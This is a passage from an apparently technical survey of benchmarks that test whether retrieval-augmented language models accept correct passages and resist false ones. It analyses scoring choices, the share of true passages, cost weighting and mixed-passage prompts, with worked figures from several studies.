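The strict score requires a model to succeed on both halves of a pair. It makes the most difference for a model that always answers or always abstains. Such a model gets zero, but an average of its two separate scores could still give it 50%. The best strict score among the 39 models was 64.4%, from Qwen3.5-9B in its reasoning mode. That model answered 78.4% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 82.7% of the unanswerable ones. If success on one half of a pair were independent of success on the other, these rates would give a strict score of about 65%, close to the actual figure.

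Zhang and colleagues also show why the sufficient and insufficient passages should belong to the same question. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer when the passage sufficed and abstain when it didn't, but took all the sufficient passages from multi-document questions and all the insufficient ones from single-document questions. When tested on the same mix, the model got 81.8% of the answerable multi-document questions right and abstained on 98.6% of the unanswerable single-document ones. On the opposite mix, it got only 32.3% of the answerable single-document questions right and abstained on only 36.6% of the unanswerable multi-document ones. It had apparently learned to recognise the dataset, which a test with only the training mix would not have revealed. Swapping the sources in training reversed the pattern. When training used both passages for each question, the same model scored between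 76% and 86% on all four measures.

Tests of true and false passages carry the same danger. In RedditQA, the false passages are forum posts and the correct ones come from other online sources, so a model could do well by distrusting anything that reads like a forum post. That might be reasonable on the open web, but it is a different skill from checking the claim and would fail on a false claim in a well-written article.

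Strict pair scoring is hard to apply to pairs of true and false passages, however. Suppose a question counted only if the model answered it correctly with both. A model that always followed the passage would score zero, as it should. But a model can answer correctly with the false passage only if it already knows the answer, so a model that always chose correctly between the passage and its memory would score its closed-book accuracy. A model that ignored every passage would get the same score, so the score couldn't reward accepting a correction. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because abstaining is the right response to an insufficient passage whether or not the model remembers the answer.

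PFaithBench contains one direct comparison of true and false passages on current models, though Zhang and colleagues use it for a different purpose. A quarter of its items pair a question from ConFiQA with its original true passage, and another quarter pair the same questions with counterfactual passages. With the true passages, Gemma 4 31B answered 85.5% of questions correctly. With the counterfactual passages, it gave the passage's false answer 42.1% of the time, abstained 13.3% of the time, and gave some other response 44.6% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B in its reasoning mode answered 89.6% correctly with the true passages. With the counterfactual passages, it gave the false answer 54.2% of the time, abstained 4.1% of the time, and gave some other response 41.7% of the time. PFaithBench marks these other responses as wrong. Some are probably the true fact from memory, which a test of resistance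 would mark as right, and some are probably mistakes. Separating the two would allow the existing results to be used as a joint test of both abilities.

### Misleading examples in place of passages

A prompt can mislead without stating any false fact about the question. FakeContext-Bench, from *When Context Misleads*, uses worked examples that all follow the same false rule. Language models are good at learning a pattern from a few examples and applying it, an ability known as in-context learning. The benchmark tests whether a model will avoid applying a pattern it has correctly learned.

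In one item, a person describes their own theory of mechanics, in which the net force on a moving object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time taken. Three worked examples apply the formula correctly. The model must then give the "actual average net force" on a real 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The theory gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons. Real physics uses the change in velocity, so the correct answer is 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons. An answer of 24 shows that the model used the false rule correctly but wrongly treated it as true.

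There are 700 such theories, divided equally among physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, history, computer science and statistics, with five versions of each. About 200 are based on pseudoscience that people have actually posted online, and the authors made up the rest in the same style. The main score compares only the two expected answers:

Reality Rate = real-world answers / (real-world answers + answers from the false rule)

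A model could reach a Reality Rate of 100% by knowing the textbook rules and ignoring the examples, so the paper also tests models on ICLEval, a separate benchmark of 2,040 items in which the examples are valid and the model should follow them. From the smallest Qwen3 base model tested (0.6 billion parameters) to the largest (14 billion), ICLEval accuracy rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. The paper calls this fall an inverse-scaling trend, meaning that larger models do worse.

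Resistance to misleading context fell only slightly as the models grew. The Reality Rate was 27.7% at 4 billion parameters and 27.5% at 8 billion, so nearly all of the fall comes at the last increase in size. It is safer to conclude that larger models didn't get better at resisting than that they resist less. That is still striking, because accuracy on ICLEval, which measures learning from context, rose by 27 points over the same range.

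Removing the worked examples raised the Reality Rate by an average of 29.8 points, and removing only the person's statement of their theory raised it by 7.5. The examples evidently mislead the models much more than the statement does. Removing both raised the rate by 43.8 points, which would bring these models to roughly 70%. They fall short of 100% even with nothing to mislead them, presumably because they don't always know the textbook rule. A model's knowledge therefore limits its Reality Rate, much as it limits false-context accuracy, and the score doesn't correct for this.

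The paper also tested six models from 2026:

| Model | Real-world answer | Answer from the false rule | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 13.6% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash very likely can calculate a net force. It probably treated the prompt as a request to continue the pattern, since a series of worked examples ending in "Answer:" usually is one. The word "actual" in the question is meant to rule out this reading, but the person in the prompt also claims that the theory describes actual objects. In some of these failures, the model may therefore have interpreted the request differently from the test's designers. The same ambiguity lets one test reward an answer that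 another penalises.

The scoring program may also slightly underrate the models. It searches each response for the two expected answers and, when it finds both, uses the end of the response to decide which one the model chose. The authors checked 100 such responses by hand. The program's label matched the human label for all 43 responses in which the model chose the false rule, but for only 47 of the 54 in which it chose the real answer. A model that explains the false theory before rejecting it would be the most likely to get too low a score.

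ICLEval and FakeContext-Bench use separate sets of prompts, so combining them has the weakness that Zhang and colleagues identified. A model could do well on both by applying the pattern in the prompt unless someone there describes a private theory. The authors tested for this shortcut in a version of Qwen3-8B they had trained to resist false rules. They called the same rule private in one prompt and official in another, and said in both that it applied to the question. The model gave the same answer to both prompts 96.8% of the time, so the word "private" alone usually didn't make it reject a rule.

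## How does the share of true passages in a test decide which method wins?

In Huang and colleagues' test, exactly half of the passages were correct. Real systems can see a very different mix, from the insurer's few false passages to the many that a web-search chatbot may meet on a disputed claim. The fraction of test items whose passage is correct is the true-context share, with the symbol π (a variable here, not 3.14). A method's accuracy depends on it in a simple way:

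accuracy = π × true-context accuracy + (1 − π) × false-context accuracy

A method that scores 90% with correct passages and 40% with false ones gets 80% on a test where four in five passages are correct, and 50% on a test where only one in five is.

When accuracy is plotted against π, the share of true passages in the test, each method's results form a straight line from its false-context accuracy at π = 0 to its true-context accuracy at π = 100%. The line is steep for a method whose accuracy depends heavily on the quality of its passages. For a model that answers without passages, the line is flat at its closed-book accuracy. A single reported score is one point on a line. Where two lines cross, the ranking of the two methods reverses.

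### Four winners from one set of results

Huang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o mini contain three such crossings. The plain prompt is their baseline, and the warning prompt says that the passage may be wrong. With explicit reasoning, the model answers once from memory and once from the passage, then reasons about which answer to trust more. The first two columns of figures are averages over the six datasets, calculated from the paper's results, and the other columns are calculated with the formula.

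| Method | True-context accuracy | False-context accuracy | π = 10% | π = 50% | π = 60% | π = 90% | π = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Explicit reasoning | 87.1 | 51.9 | 55.4 | 69.5 | 73.0 | 83.5 | 86.7 |
| Warning prompt | 91.6 | 46.2 | 50.7 | 68.9 | 73.4 | 87.1 | 91.2 |
| Plain prompt | 93.3 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 85.0 | 92.5 |

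Ignoring the passages is best when fewer than 20.3% of them are true. Explicit reasoning is best from 20.3% to 55.5%, the warning prompt from 55.5% to 95.5%, and the plain prompt above that. The six other methods that Huang and colleagues tried with this model are never best.

Explicit reasoning therefore wins on their half-and-half score, but the warning prompt would win on a test with 60% true passages, each by only about half a point. The share of true passages at which the methods tie is sensitive to small changes in score because the two lines run close together. It would have been about 51% if explicit reasoning had scored one point lower with false passages, and about 61% if explicit reasoning had scored one point higher with true passages.

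In the test where half the passages are true, the plain prompt comes last of the four methods, nearly 18 points behind the winner. When 99% of passages are true, it beats that winner by almost six points, so a developer with very clean documents would lose accuracy by choosing the method that did best in the test.

The share of true passages at which one method overtakes another also differs between models. For Llama-3-8B, when half the passages are true, the version that Huang and colleagues trained to weigh the two sources scores best, at 62.4 against 51.0 for the plain prompt. But the plain prompt overtakes it once 77.5% of passages are true, and leads by about five points at 90%.

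Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, found the same pattern on a benchmark they built, GRACE. Its questions come with a small set of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and in one version the fact that gives the answer names the wrong person, place or thing. Their score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Three of the methods they ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lead in turn:

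| Method | Score with right facts | Score with a wrong fact | Leads when π is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRead (never reads the supplied facts) | 1.2 | −1.5 | below about 15% |
| Astute RAG (gives priority to memory) | 40.1 | −8.4 | about 15% to 61% |
| USC (takes a vote among sampled answers) | 71.6 | −56.9 | above about 61% |

Pham Van and Tran also prove that the best score available to someone who knows π, the share of correct contexts, is a convex function of π. This score is higher than that of any fixed method wherever that method isn't optimal. They built a system that takes π as an input. On GRACE with Qwen, it beat the best fixed method by 21 to 26 points when half or fewer of the contexts were correct, but by only 1.5 points, within the margin of error, when 99% were correct. These margins are probably too high because GRACE was also their development data.

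The line is straight only if a method treats a false passage the same way whether false passages are rare or common, an assumption researchers call label shift. The assumption fails if the kind of false passage changes. A model that rejects "Blob Lawnface" may accept a plausible wrong name, so its false-context accuracy would be lower in use than in the test, and every crossing that depends on that accuracy would move.

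Sometimes π, the share of true passages, is a by-product of how a test was built. Wu and colleagues altered each ClashEval document up to ten times. Pham Van and Tran ran the methods on every version, so they tested 1,247 original documents and 9,695 altered ones, a π of only 11.4%. With Llama-3.1-8B, GenRead, which never reads the document, scored −9.5 and beat their own system, which scored −29.1. On the original documents alone, GenRead was 53.9 points behind. Those figures imply that GenRead led by about 29 points on the altered documents, and that its overall lead would disappear if π were about 35%. With two altered copies per question instead of up to ten, π would be 33% and the two methods would almost tie.

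### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital might be much more worried about a model that repeats a false drug dose than about one that misses a true update, and a news service might have the opposite priority. Let an error cost a when the passage is true and b when it is false. The average cost per question is then:

cost = π × a × (1 − true-context accuracy) + (1 − π) × b × (1 − false-context accuracy)

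The costs only ever appear multiplied by π and 1 − π, so changing them has the same effect on the ranking as changing the mix of passages. The equivalent mix, π′, is easiest to find through odds, the ratio of true passages to false ones:

π′ / (1 − π′) = π / (1 − π) × a / b

If 90% of the hospital's passages are true, the odds that a passage is true are 9 to 1. If errors on false passages are ten times as harmful as errors on true ones, the adjusted odds are 0.9 to 1, so the hospital should choose a method as if 47% of its passages were true. With GPT-4o mini, it should therefore use explicit reasoning, although the warning prompt is more accurate when 90% of passages are true. If the news service has the same passages but considers missed updates three times as harmful as errors on false passages, its adjusted odds are 27 to 1. It should choose as if 96% of its passages were true, which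 favors the plain prompt.

Pham Van and Tran use the same arithmetic inside their system. A change in π adds a constant to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that an answer taken from the context is right. A change in the relative value of true and false statements adds a constant to the log-odds that set how confidently the system states what the model remembers.

Abstention makes errors harder to weigh, because true-context and false-context accuracy count a refusal and a wrong answer as the same failure. Pham Van and Tran tested Llama-3.1-8B on 267 GRACE questions that it could answer from memory, supplying a wrong fact with each. With an ordinary prompt, the model was right on 12.0%, abstained on 68.2% and was wrong on 19.9%. With AdaCAD, a decoding method that amplifies the influence of the context, it was right on 12.7%, abstained on 17.6% and was wrong on 69.7%. The false-context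 accuracies differ by less than a percentage point, but AdaCAD produced three and a half times as many wrong answers.

How often a system should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses nine points, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. GenRead won on ClashEval partly because it abstained on 62% of the questions, and caution helps on a test where most documents are false.

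### How much the model already knows

The share of questions that the model can answer without the passage, its closed-book accuracy m, changes results as much as π does. A model that reads perfectly and always follows the passage scores π, while one that always ignores the passage scores m. Ignoring the passage therefore beats following it whenever m is higher than π, even if most of the passages are true.

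Real models fall between these extremes, but their break-even point is easy to calculate. Passages start to help when π exceeds:

(closed-book accuracy − false-context accuracy) / (true-context accuracy − false-context accuracy)

In Huang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o with the plain prompt, the share of passages that must be true for retrieval to help varies widely between question sets. On TriviaQA the model scored 90.7% closed-book, 96.0% with true passages and 23.3% with false ones, so retrieval would help only if more than about 93% of the passages were true. On ClashEval's questions the corresponding scores were 39.0%, 84.7% and 24.7%, which lowers the required share to about 24%. A developer who tested retrieval only on well-known trivia might therefore drop it, while testing only on obscure facts might lead them to keep it in a system whose documents are mostly wrong.

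Knowledge also changes what a balanced test measures. If true passages are spread evenly over questions the model knows and questions it doesn't, then among the items where exactly one source is right, the odds that it is the passage are:

π / (1 − π) × (1 − m) / m

When half of the passages are true, the passage is the right source in a share 1 − m of these items. That share is 9.3% for GPT-4o on TriviaQA, or about one test of accepting a correction for every ten tests of resisting an error. On ClashEval's questions it is 61%. The same design therefore mostly tests resistance when the model knows most of the answers, and correction when it knows few of them.

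### Filtering questions by each model's memory

Many researchers deal with this as Wu and colleagues do, by measuring resistance only on the questions a model got right closed-book and correction only on those it got wrong. Sorting the questions this way is necessary for finding out why a model fails, but it makes comparisons between models unreliable because each model is tested on a different set of questions.

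Measuring resistance only on questions a model answers correctly without a passage can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a test has 50 questions about famous facts and 50 about obscure ones, and any model that answers a question correctly without a passage keeps that answer when shown a false one 80% of the time for famous facts and 20% of the time for obscure ones. A small model that answers only the famous questions correctly keeps 40 of its 50 correct answers, a resistance rate of 80%. A large model that answers all 100 correctly keeps 40 famous answers and 10 obscure ones, a rate of 50%. The large model does at least as well on every question but has a much lower resistance rate. False-context accuracy over all 100 questions ranks them correctly, at 50% for the large model and 40% for the small one.

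ClashEval may have this problem. GPT-4o answered about twice as many questions correctly from memory as Llama-3, so Wu and colleagues measured its resistance on about twice as many questions. The additional questions presumably cover facts that fewer models get right. Since models are more likely to follow a misleading passage when they are less confident, GPT-4o may have had the harder test. The published averages don't show how much of the difference between the models comes from the difference in questions.

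One closed-book answer is also a rough measure of what a model knows. Pham Van and Tran removed a fact needed for the answer from the context, then asked Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write down relevant facts from memory. The model produced the missing fact 37.8% of the time on questions it had answered wrongly closed-book. A filter based on one closed-book answer would classify all of those questions as ones the model doesn't know.

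Filtering can also decide how many items of each kind a test contains. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied medical conversations in which a user pushes the model to change its diagnosis. The misleading input comes from the user instead of a retrieved passage, but the test has the same two sides. If the model's first answer is right, the user applies pressure without evidence, for example by claiming to be a senior doctor, and the model should keep its diagnosis. If the first answer is wrong, the user supplies valid clinical evidence and the model should change it. The overall score combines both cases.

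The table compares three training methods. The first column comes from the paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B, and the other two come from its combined test, for which the paper doesn't name the model. R-FT, Xiao and colleagues' own method, trains the model on examples of keeping a correct diagnosis under pressure.

| Method | First answer right | Wrong answers corrected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
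| DuET-PD | 74.38% | 98.01% | 35.69% |
| PBT | 74.50% | 78.43% | 68.38% |
| R-FT | 76.88% | 59.69% | 90.00% |

R-FT fails to correct two in five wrong answers but still scores 90% on the combined test. If that test used the same model, only about 23% of its items tested whether the model corrects a wrong answer. The rest tested whether it keeps a correct one, and R-FT would have had to do so on about 99% of them to reach 90%. A model that never changed its answer would correct no mistakes but score about 75% on this test, more than either DuET-PD or PBT.

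R-FT would still win if the test had equal numbers of the two kinds of item, scoring about 79% to PBT's 72%. PBT would overtake it only if corrections made up roughly 65% of the test. R-FT's lead over the other two methods is therefore fairly secure, but its 90% score is weak evidence of how it would handle a clinician's corrections.

The imbalance comes partly from the choice of questions. Xiao and colleagues used 800 questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all answered correctly, so that failures would reflect a lack of firmness rather than of knowledge. This suits their main experiment, but it removes the hard questions that a test of correction needs, where a model is most likely to start out wrong. GPT-4o answered 97.88% of the 800 questions correctly before any pressure, so only about 17 could have tested whether it accepts a correction.

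The filter was also unstable. Xiao and colleagues selected the questions with the models' randomness turned off but ran the experiment with a little randomness on. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered only 93.75% of them correctly before anyone had challenged it. In a test that relied on the first run alone, those errors would look like the model giving in to the user.

### How often are retrieved passages wrong?

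No one has measured π, and benchmarks are a poor guide to choosing it. Wu and colleagues state that their dataset has an "enriched rate of contextual errors" and that its results don't represent bias rates in real use. Studies of real search results are more useful, although most report how many questions have sources that disagree, not what share of passages are wrong.

In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators examined Google results for 458 queries, about nine per query. They found misinformation in only five cases. Outdated information caused a conflict in 62, and 161 had no conflict. The remaining 230 involved differences of opinion or complementary answers, for which "true" and "false" are often the wrong labels. Cattan and colleagues suggest that misinformation is rare among top results because search engines demote unreliable pages. They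 also warn that they chose queries likely to produce conflicts, so these aren't natural rates.

We can still estimate π roughly. Of the 228 queries with a single correct answer, 67 had at least one false or outdated result. If half of the results for those 67 were wrong, about 85% of all results would be right. If only one in ten were wrong, about 97% would be right. The share should be higher for ordinary queries, since Cattan and colleagues looked for difficult ones. On the other hand, a query whose results all repeat the same mistake would count as having no conflict, so the estimate could be too high.

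Other studies find more disagreement. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), about 25% of unambiguous questions had conflicting answers among their Google results. At least half of the results supported one answer in only 29% of those conflicts. Pham Van and Tran cite a 2026 benchmark in which 57% of web queries retrieved contradictory paragraphs. These conflict rates don't measure the share of false passages, because one wrong page among ten is enough to create a conflict.

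Google's own answers also disagree with one another. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared the company's AI-written summaries with the web page extracts it displays for 322 queries about baby care and pregnancy. The two were inconsistent for 32.3% of queries, most often because they gave different numbers. Only 1.8% were yes-or-no contradictions, and some of the other differences concerned the conditions under which advice applies, so both answers could be acceptable.

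Outdated pages are common in Cattan and colleagues' data, which affects more than the value of π. Test designers usually write false passages that contradict what a model remembers. But an outdated page, like the old list of marathon records, often matches the model's memory, so memory can't help the model reject it. A test built from invented errors may therefore overstate false-context accuracy on outdated pages, the most common kind of wrong passage on the web.

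A single average can also hide large differences between queries. Someone who plants a false page chooses the question it will affect, and for that question the share of true passages may be close to zero. Most systems also supply several passages at once, so one prompt can contain both true and false ones.

### What to report

A joint test should report each model's closed-book, true-context and false-context accuracy on the same questions. From these, readers can calculate the score for any share π of true passages, weight some errors more heavily than others, and find the share at which passages start to help. Prior bias and context bias help diagnose failures, but they can't replace the three accuracies, because converting them into an overall score requires knowing how many questions of each kind the model faced. The test should also count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

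A comparison of methods should include closed-book answering and state the range of π over which each method wins. It should also give error margins for the ends of each range, which researchers can get by repeatedly resampling the questions. For GPT-4o mini, a one-point change in one score moved the boundary between explicit reasoning and the warning prompt by about five points.

A developer can estimate π by checking a sample of retrieved passages by hand. If 190 of 200 are right, the estimate is 95%, give or take about three points. That margin includes 95.5%, the point at which the plain prompt overtakes the warning prompt. The choice may still be easy, because across the rough range of 85% to 97% from Cattan and colleagues' data, the warning prompt would be four points better at the low end and about half a point worse at the high end.

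## What happens when true and false passages appear in the same prompt?

Huang and colleagues put one passage in each prompt and made half of the passages false, so a model that always accepts what it reads scores 50%. Putting one true and one false passage in every prompt would also make half of the passages false, but it would be a different test, because a model can't accept both passages when they disagree and has to choose between them.

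Choosing between two passages can be easier than judging one alone. Suppose the August marathon question comes only with the page that names Kipchoge as record holder. The model can check that page only against its memory, which is out of date. If the report of Sawe's run is in the same prompt, the model can compare the two and see that one describes a much later race. It could give the right time without remembering anything about marathons. A score on mixed prompts therefore measures both how well a model weighs evidence and how far it trusts its memory.

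Accuracy changes in a straight line as the share of false passages in a whole test set changes, but it need not do so as false passages replace true ones inside a single prompt. With three passages, a model that answers from one picked at random is right 100%, 67%, 33% and 0% of the time as the number of false passages rises from zero to three. A model that follows the majority scores 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, and one that ignores the passages stays at its closed-book accuracy. A plot of accuracy against the amount of misinformation in the prompt is a dose curve, by analogy with a drug trial.

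### What one more false passage does

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, ran GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from TruthfulQA. Each question came with three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false. The correct passages were extracts from Wikipedia, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the false ones in the tone of an encyclopedia. The prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The main measure covers only questions that a model had answered correctly from memory:

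override rate = questions now answered wrongly / questions answered correctly from memory

| Passages in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 37.8% (28 of 74) | 41.7% (20 of 48) |
| Two correct, one false | 41.9% (31) | 47.9% (23) |
| One correct, two false | 45.9% (34) | 58.3% (28) |
| Three false | 56.8% (42) | 56.3% (27) |

The counts are calculated from the published rates. (The paper gives 49 as the number of questions Llama knew, but its rates fit 48.)

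The first row is the strangest. GPT-4o answered 74 questions correctly from memory, but got 28 of them wrong when given passages that were supposed to be correct. Even if the passages had corrected its answers to the other 26 questions, it would have scored 72%, below its 74% without passages. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatic search, which matched words in the question and answer, returned noisy or incomplete text.

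The paper's ratings of how confidently the models worded their wrong answers, from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite), support this explanation. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.607 points higher with three false passages than with three correct ones. Since the maximum is 2, the average with correct passages was at most 0.393, so at least 60% of those wrong answers were hedged. Many were probably responses that the passages didn't settle the question, which the override rate counts the same as confident falsehoods.

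With three false passages, GPT-4o answered only 14 fewer questions correctly than in the first row, and eight of those losses came when the last correct passage was removed. Yigit-Sert describes a sharp break for Llama at two false passages, but the drop is five questions, and Llama answered one more question correctly with three false passages than with two. Statistical tests on all 100 questions show that accuracy depends on the mix of true and false passages for both models, but the sample is too small to show the shape of that relationship.

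Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, found a much steeper drop on a larger sample. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets whose questions require facts from several documents, and had a language model write false documents that supported a wrong answer. The table shows results on one dataset, HotPotQA, for ordinary retrieval, which gives the model the five documents most similar to the question. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

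| Model | No documents | True documents only | One false document added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 16.5% | 43.9% | 20.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 18.9% | 49.9% | 19.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.6% | 36.3% | 18.5% |

A single false document, at most a fifth of what the model read, removed nearly all the benefit of retrieval. If the harm had been proportional to that share, Llama3-8B would still have scored about 40%.

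The type of question probably explains part of this. The model has to combine true evidence from several documents, while the false document can state its answer directly. For example, one question is about a deal with Walt Disney over the Oregon Duck mascot, and the correct answer is Donald Duck. The false document calls Donald Duck's part in the deal a popular misconception and credits Mickey Mouse instead.

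Jiang and colleagues then used Mistral-7B to test how accuracy changed as they increased the number of false documents per question. Their own system, ReliableRAG, breaks documents into short factual statements, scores each statement's credibility and links the best ones into a chain of reasoning. Its accuracy barely fell, and one version improved slightly on HotPotQA. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the system extracted correct details from the false documents, which is plausible when a false document mentions the right answer in order to deny it.

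However, in that experiment the researchers supplied the credibility scores, giving every true document a 10 and every false one a 1, so a flat curve shows that the system uses correct scores well but not that it can recognise a false document. In a second set of curves, a language model assigned the scores. Rival methods that exclude low-scoring documents or reduce the model's attention to them lost a lot of accuracy as misinformation increased, while ReliableRAG lost little.

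The method's accuracy could stay fairly flat as false documents were added because it started lower. On HotPotQA with one false document, the version that had improved with more false documents scored 53.3% with correct labels, but only 33.9% when a language model estimated the labels. Simply writing those estimates into the prompt did slightly better, at 35.1%. The change in accuracy as false documents are added is therefore easy to misread without the accuracy itself.

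### Five documents instead of one

ClashEval's main results come from prompts with one document. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Claude Opus with four more documents per question, chosen for their similarity to the query. The last column below is the average of the second and fourth, which is how ClashEval calculates its reported accuracy. The one-document figures here differ from the main results by up to three points.

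| Model and number of documents | Kept a correct memory | Took the wrong passage | Took the right passage | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one | 35.5% | 58.2% | 90.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o, five | 53.5% | 38.3% | 86.8% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus, one | 60.8% | 28.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus, five | 61.8% | 23.7% | 77.8% | 69.8% |

The extra documents made GPT-4o much less likely to adopt a false answer, but its use of correct passages fell by 3.5 points. Claude Opus became only slightly more resistant to false answers, and its use of correct passages fell by 12.3 points. Opus led by more than 12 points with one document, but the two models were level with five. A developer who chose Opus based on the one-document results would not see that advantage in a system that retrieves five pages at a time.

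Wu and colleagues conclude that more documents lower overall accuracy. This holds when the prompt includes the correct passage, with accuracy over all questions falling from 94.1% to 92.2% for GPT-4o and from 93.9% to 84.3% for Opus. But on questions where memory and passage conflict, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by about seven points when both kinds of conflict were weighted equally.

When only the passage was right, the share of Opus's answers that came from neither memory nor the passage rose from 5.7% to 15.5%. Opus may have taken these answers from neighbouring documents. Its accuracy with correct passages fell most on Olympic records, from 95.3% to 82.2%, and a similar page about another event would contain many plausible wrong times.

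GPT-4o's improvement is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues don't say whether the four added documents were true or whether any contained the answer. If some repeated the original figure, GPT-4o had evidence against the altered passage, and the test measured how well it weighs evidence. If none did, the extra text may just have distracted it from the altered passage.

### When one passage agrees with memory

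*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* controls whether each passage supports or contradicts the model's remembered answer. The researchers asked a model to answer a question from memory and explain its answer, then used the explanation as the supporting passage. ChatGPT wrote a passage supporting a different answer. The researchers dropped questions on which the model changed its answer after reading its own explanation, because its memory of those answers wasn't firm. The model then chose between the remembered answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain". The table shows the memorisation ratio on PopQA, which is the share of remembered answers after excluding "uncertain" responses.

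| Passages that agree with memory | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| 1 of 3 | 50.3% | 30.0% | 34.6% |
| 1 of 2 | 65.4% | 43.0% | 58.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 75.4% | 63.3% | 65.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 91.0% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

When every passage contradicted the models' memory, they nearly always abandoned their remembered answers, provided the passages were coherent. When the researchers only swapped names, for example making London the US capital but still placing the Washington Monument in the capital, the models often kept to their memory.

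The models gave their remembered answer far more often when the prompt contained both kinds of passage than when it contained only opposing ones, and the paper calls this a strong confirmation bias. Part of the rise would occur without bias, because a model with no memory, choosing at random between one passage on each side, would go from 0% to 50%. Only the amount above 50% is evidence of bias, and that is 15 points for GPT-4 and 8 for Llama 2 7B. ChatGPT, at 43.0%, leaned slightly towards the opposing passage.

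GPT-4's bias towards its memory is clearer when most of the passages contradict it. With two passages against the remembered answer and one for it, GPT-4 still gave that answer half the time, compared with a third for random choice. All three models also favoured memory more when the number of passages doubled but the split stayed even. Some of the added passages were human-written, mostly from Wikipedia, so the type of evidence changed along with the amount.

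A high ratio isn't necessarily a fault here. The researchers kept questions that the models had answered wrongly from memory, and before filtering, GPT-4 was wrong on 48.7% of PopQA. If the opposing passage is true whenever memory is false, as in the paper's example, a model that always picked the true passage would have a ratio of about 51%. GPT-4's ratio of 65.4% shows that it leaned towards what it remembered. Splitting the same results by whether its memory was right would show how often it picked the true passage, which the ratio alone doesn't.

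The order of the passages can affect a model's answer more than its memory does. Llama 2 7B gave the remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8% when it came second. The 58.4% average over random orders therefore mostly reflects a strong preference for the passage read last, rather than a mild preference for memory. Order hardly affected GPT-4's answers.

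Position effects don't always run in the same direction. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, gives models competing answers from a trustworthy and an untrustworthy source. The Llama models relied much more on whichever source came first, while Gemma models and o3-mini were usually unaffected. No model consistently chose the trustworthy source in either order. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models were significantly less likely to abandon a belief when the evidence confirming it came first. A mixed-prompt test should therefore run every question in both orders and report the results separately.

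Another shortcut is to follow the majority. If most of the passages in a test are true, a model that does this will do well without assessing any of them. Repetition can mislead it, since several websites may have copied the same mistake. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* found that when the evidence conflicted, Llama-3.1-70B gave less weight to paraphrases than to distinct documents, but smaller models sometimes gave more weight to the paraphrases.

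A model can also miss a true answer when another answer has more supporting documents. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built 500 queries with up to three valid answers each, such as the birth years of two people called Michael Jordan. One valid answer may have three supporting documents and another only one, alongside up to two false documents and up to two irrelevant ones. The best of the standard methods they tested reached an exact-match score of 32.6%, and all of these methods did worse as the support became more uneven. The score depends on both resisting false documents and listing every valid answer, so it is hard to compare with false-context accuracy.

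### A dose curve is not a tradeoff curve

The ends of a dose curve show the model's accuracy with only true passages in the prompt (true-context accuracy) and with only false ones (false-context accuracy). These two accuracies form one operating point, the pair of scores a model has at one fixed setting. The points in between come from mixed prompts and don't add a second operating point.

A dose curve varies the mix of true and false passages while the model, its instructions and its general readiness to accept a passage stay the same. To trace a tradeoff curve, an experiment must hold the questions and passages fixed and vary how readily the model accepts them, for example by making the instructions stricter or looser. Testing only the all-true and all-false conditions under several such instructions would be more informative about the tradeoff than adding intermediate mixes under one.

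Huang and colleagues found that a warning prompt made GPT-4o mini far more resistant to false passages than the plain prompt did, with little loss on true ones. A dose curve measured only under the plain prompt would not show this, however many mixtures of true and false passages it included. The curve would fall steeply, and someone might reasonably conclude that the model can't resist false passages.

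## What does a tradeoff curve show that a pair of scores does not?

A tradeoff curve plots one model's true-context accuracy against its false-context accuracy at each value of a setting that makes the model rely more or less on passages. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with a plain prompt and a warning prompt, which gives two operating points but doesn't show how the model would behave with a milder or stronger warning.

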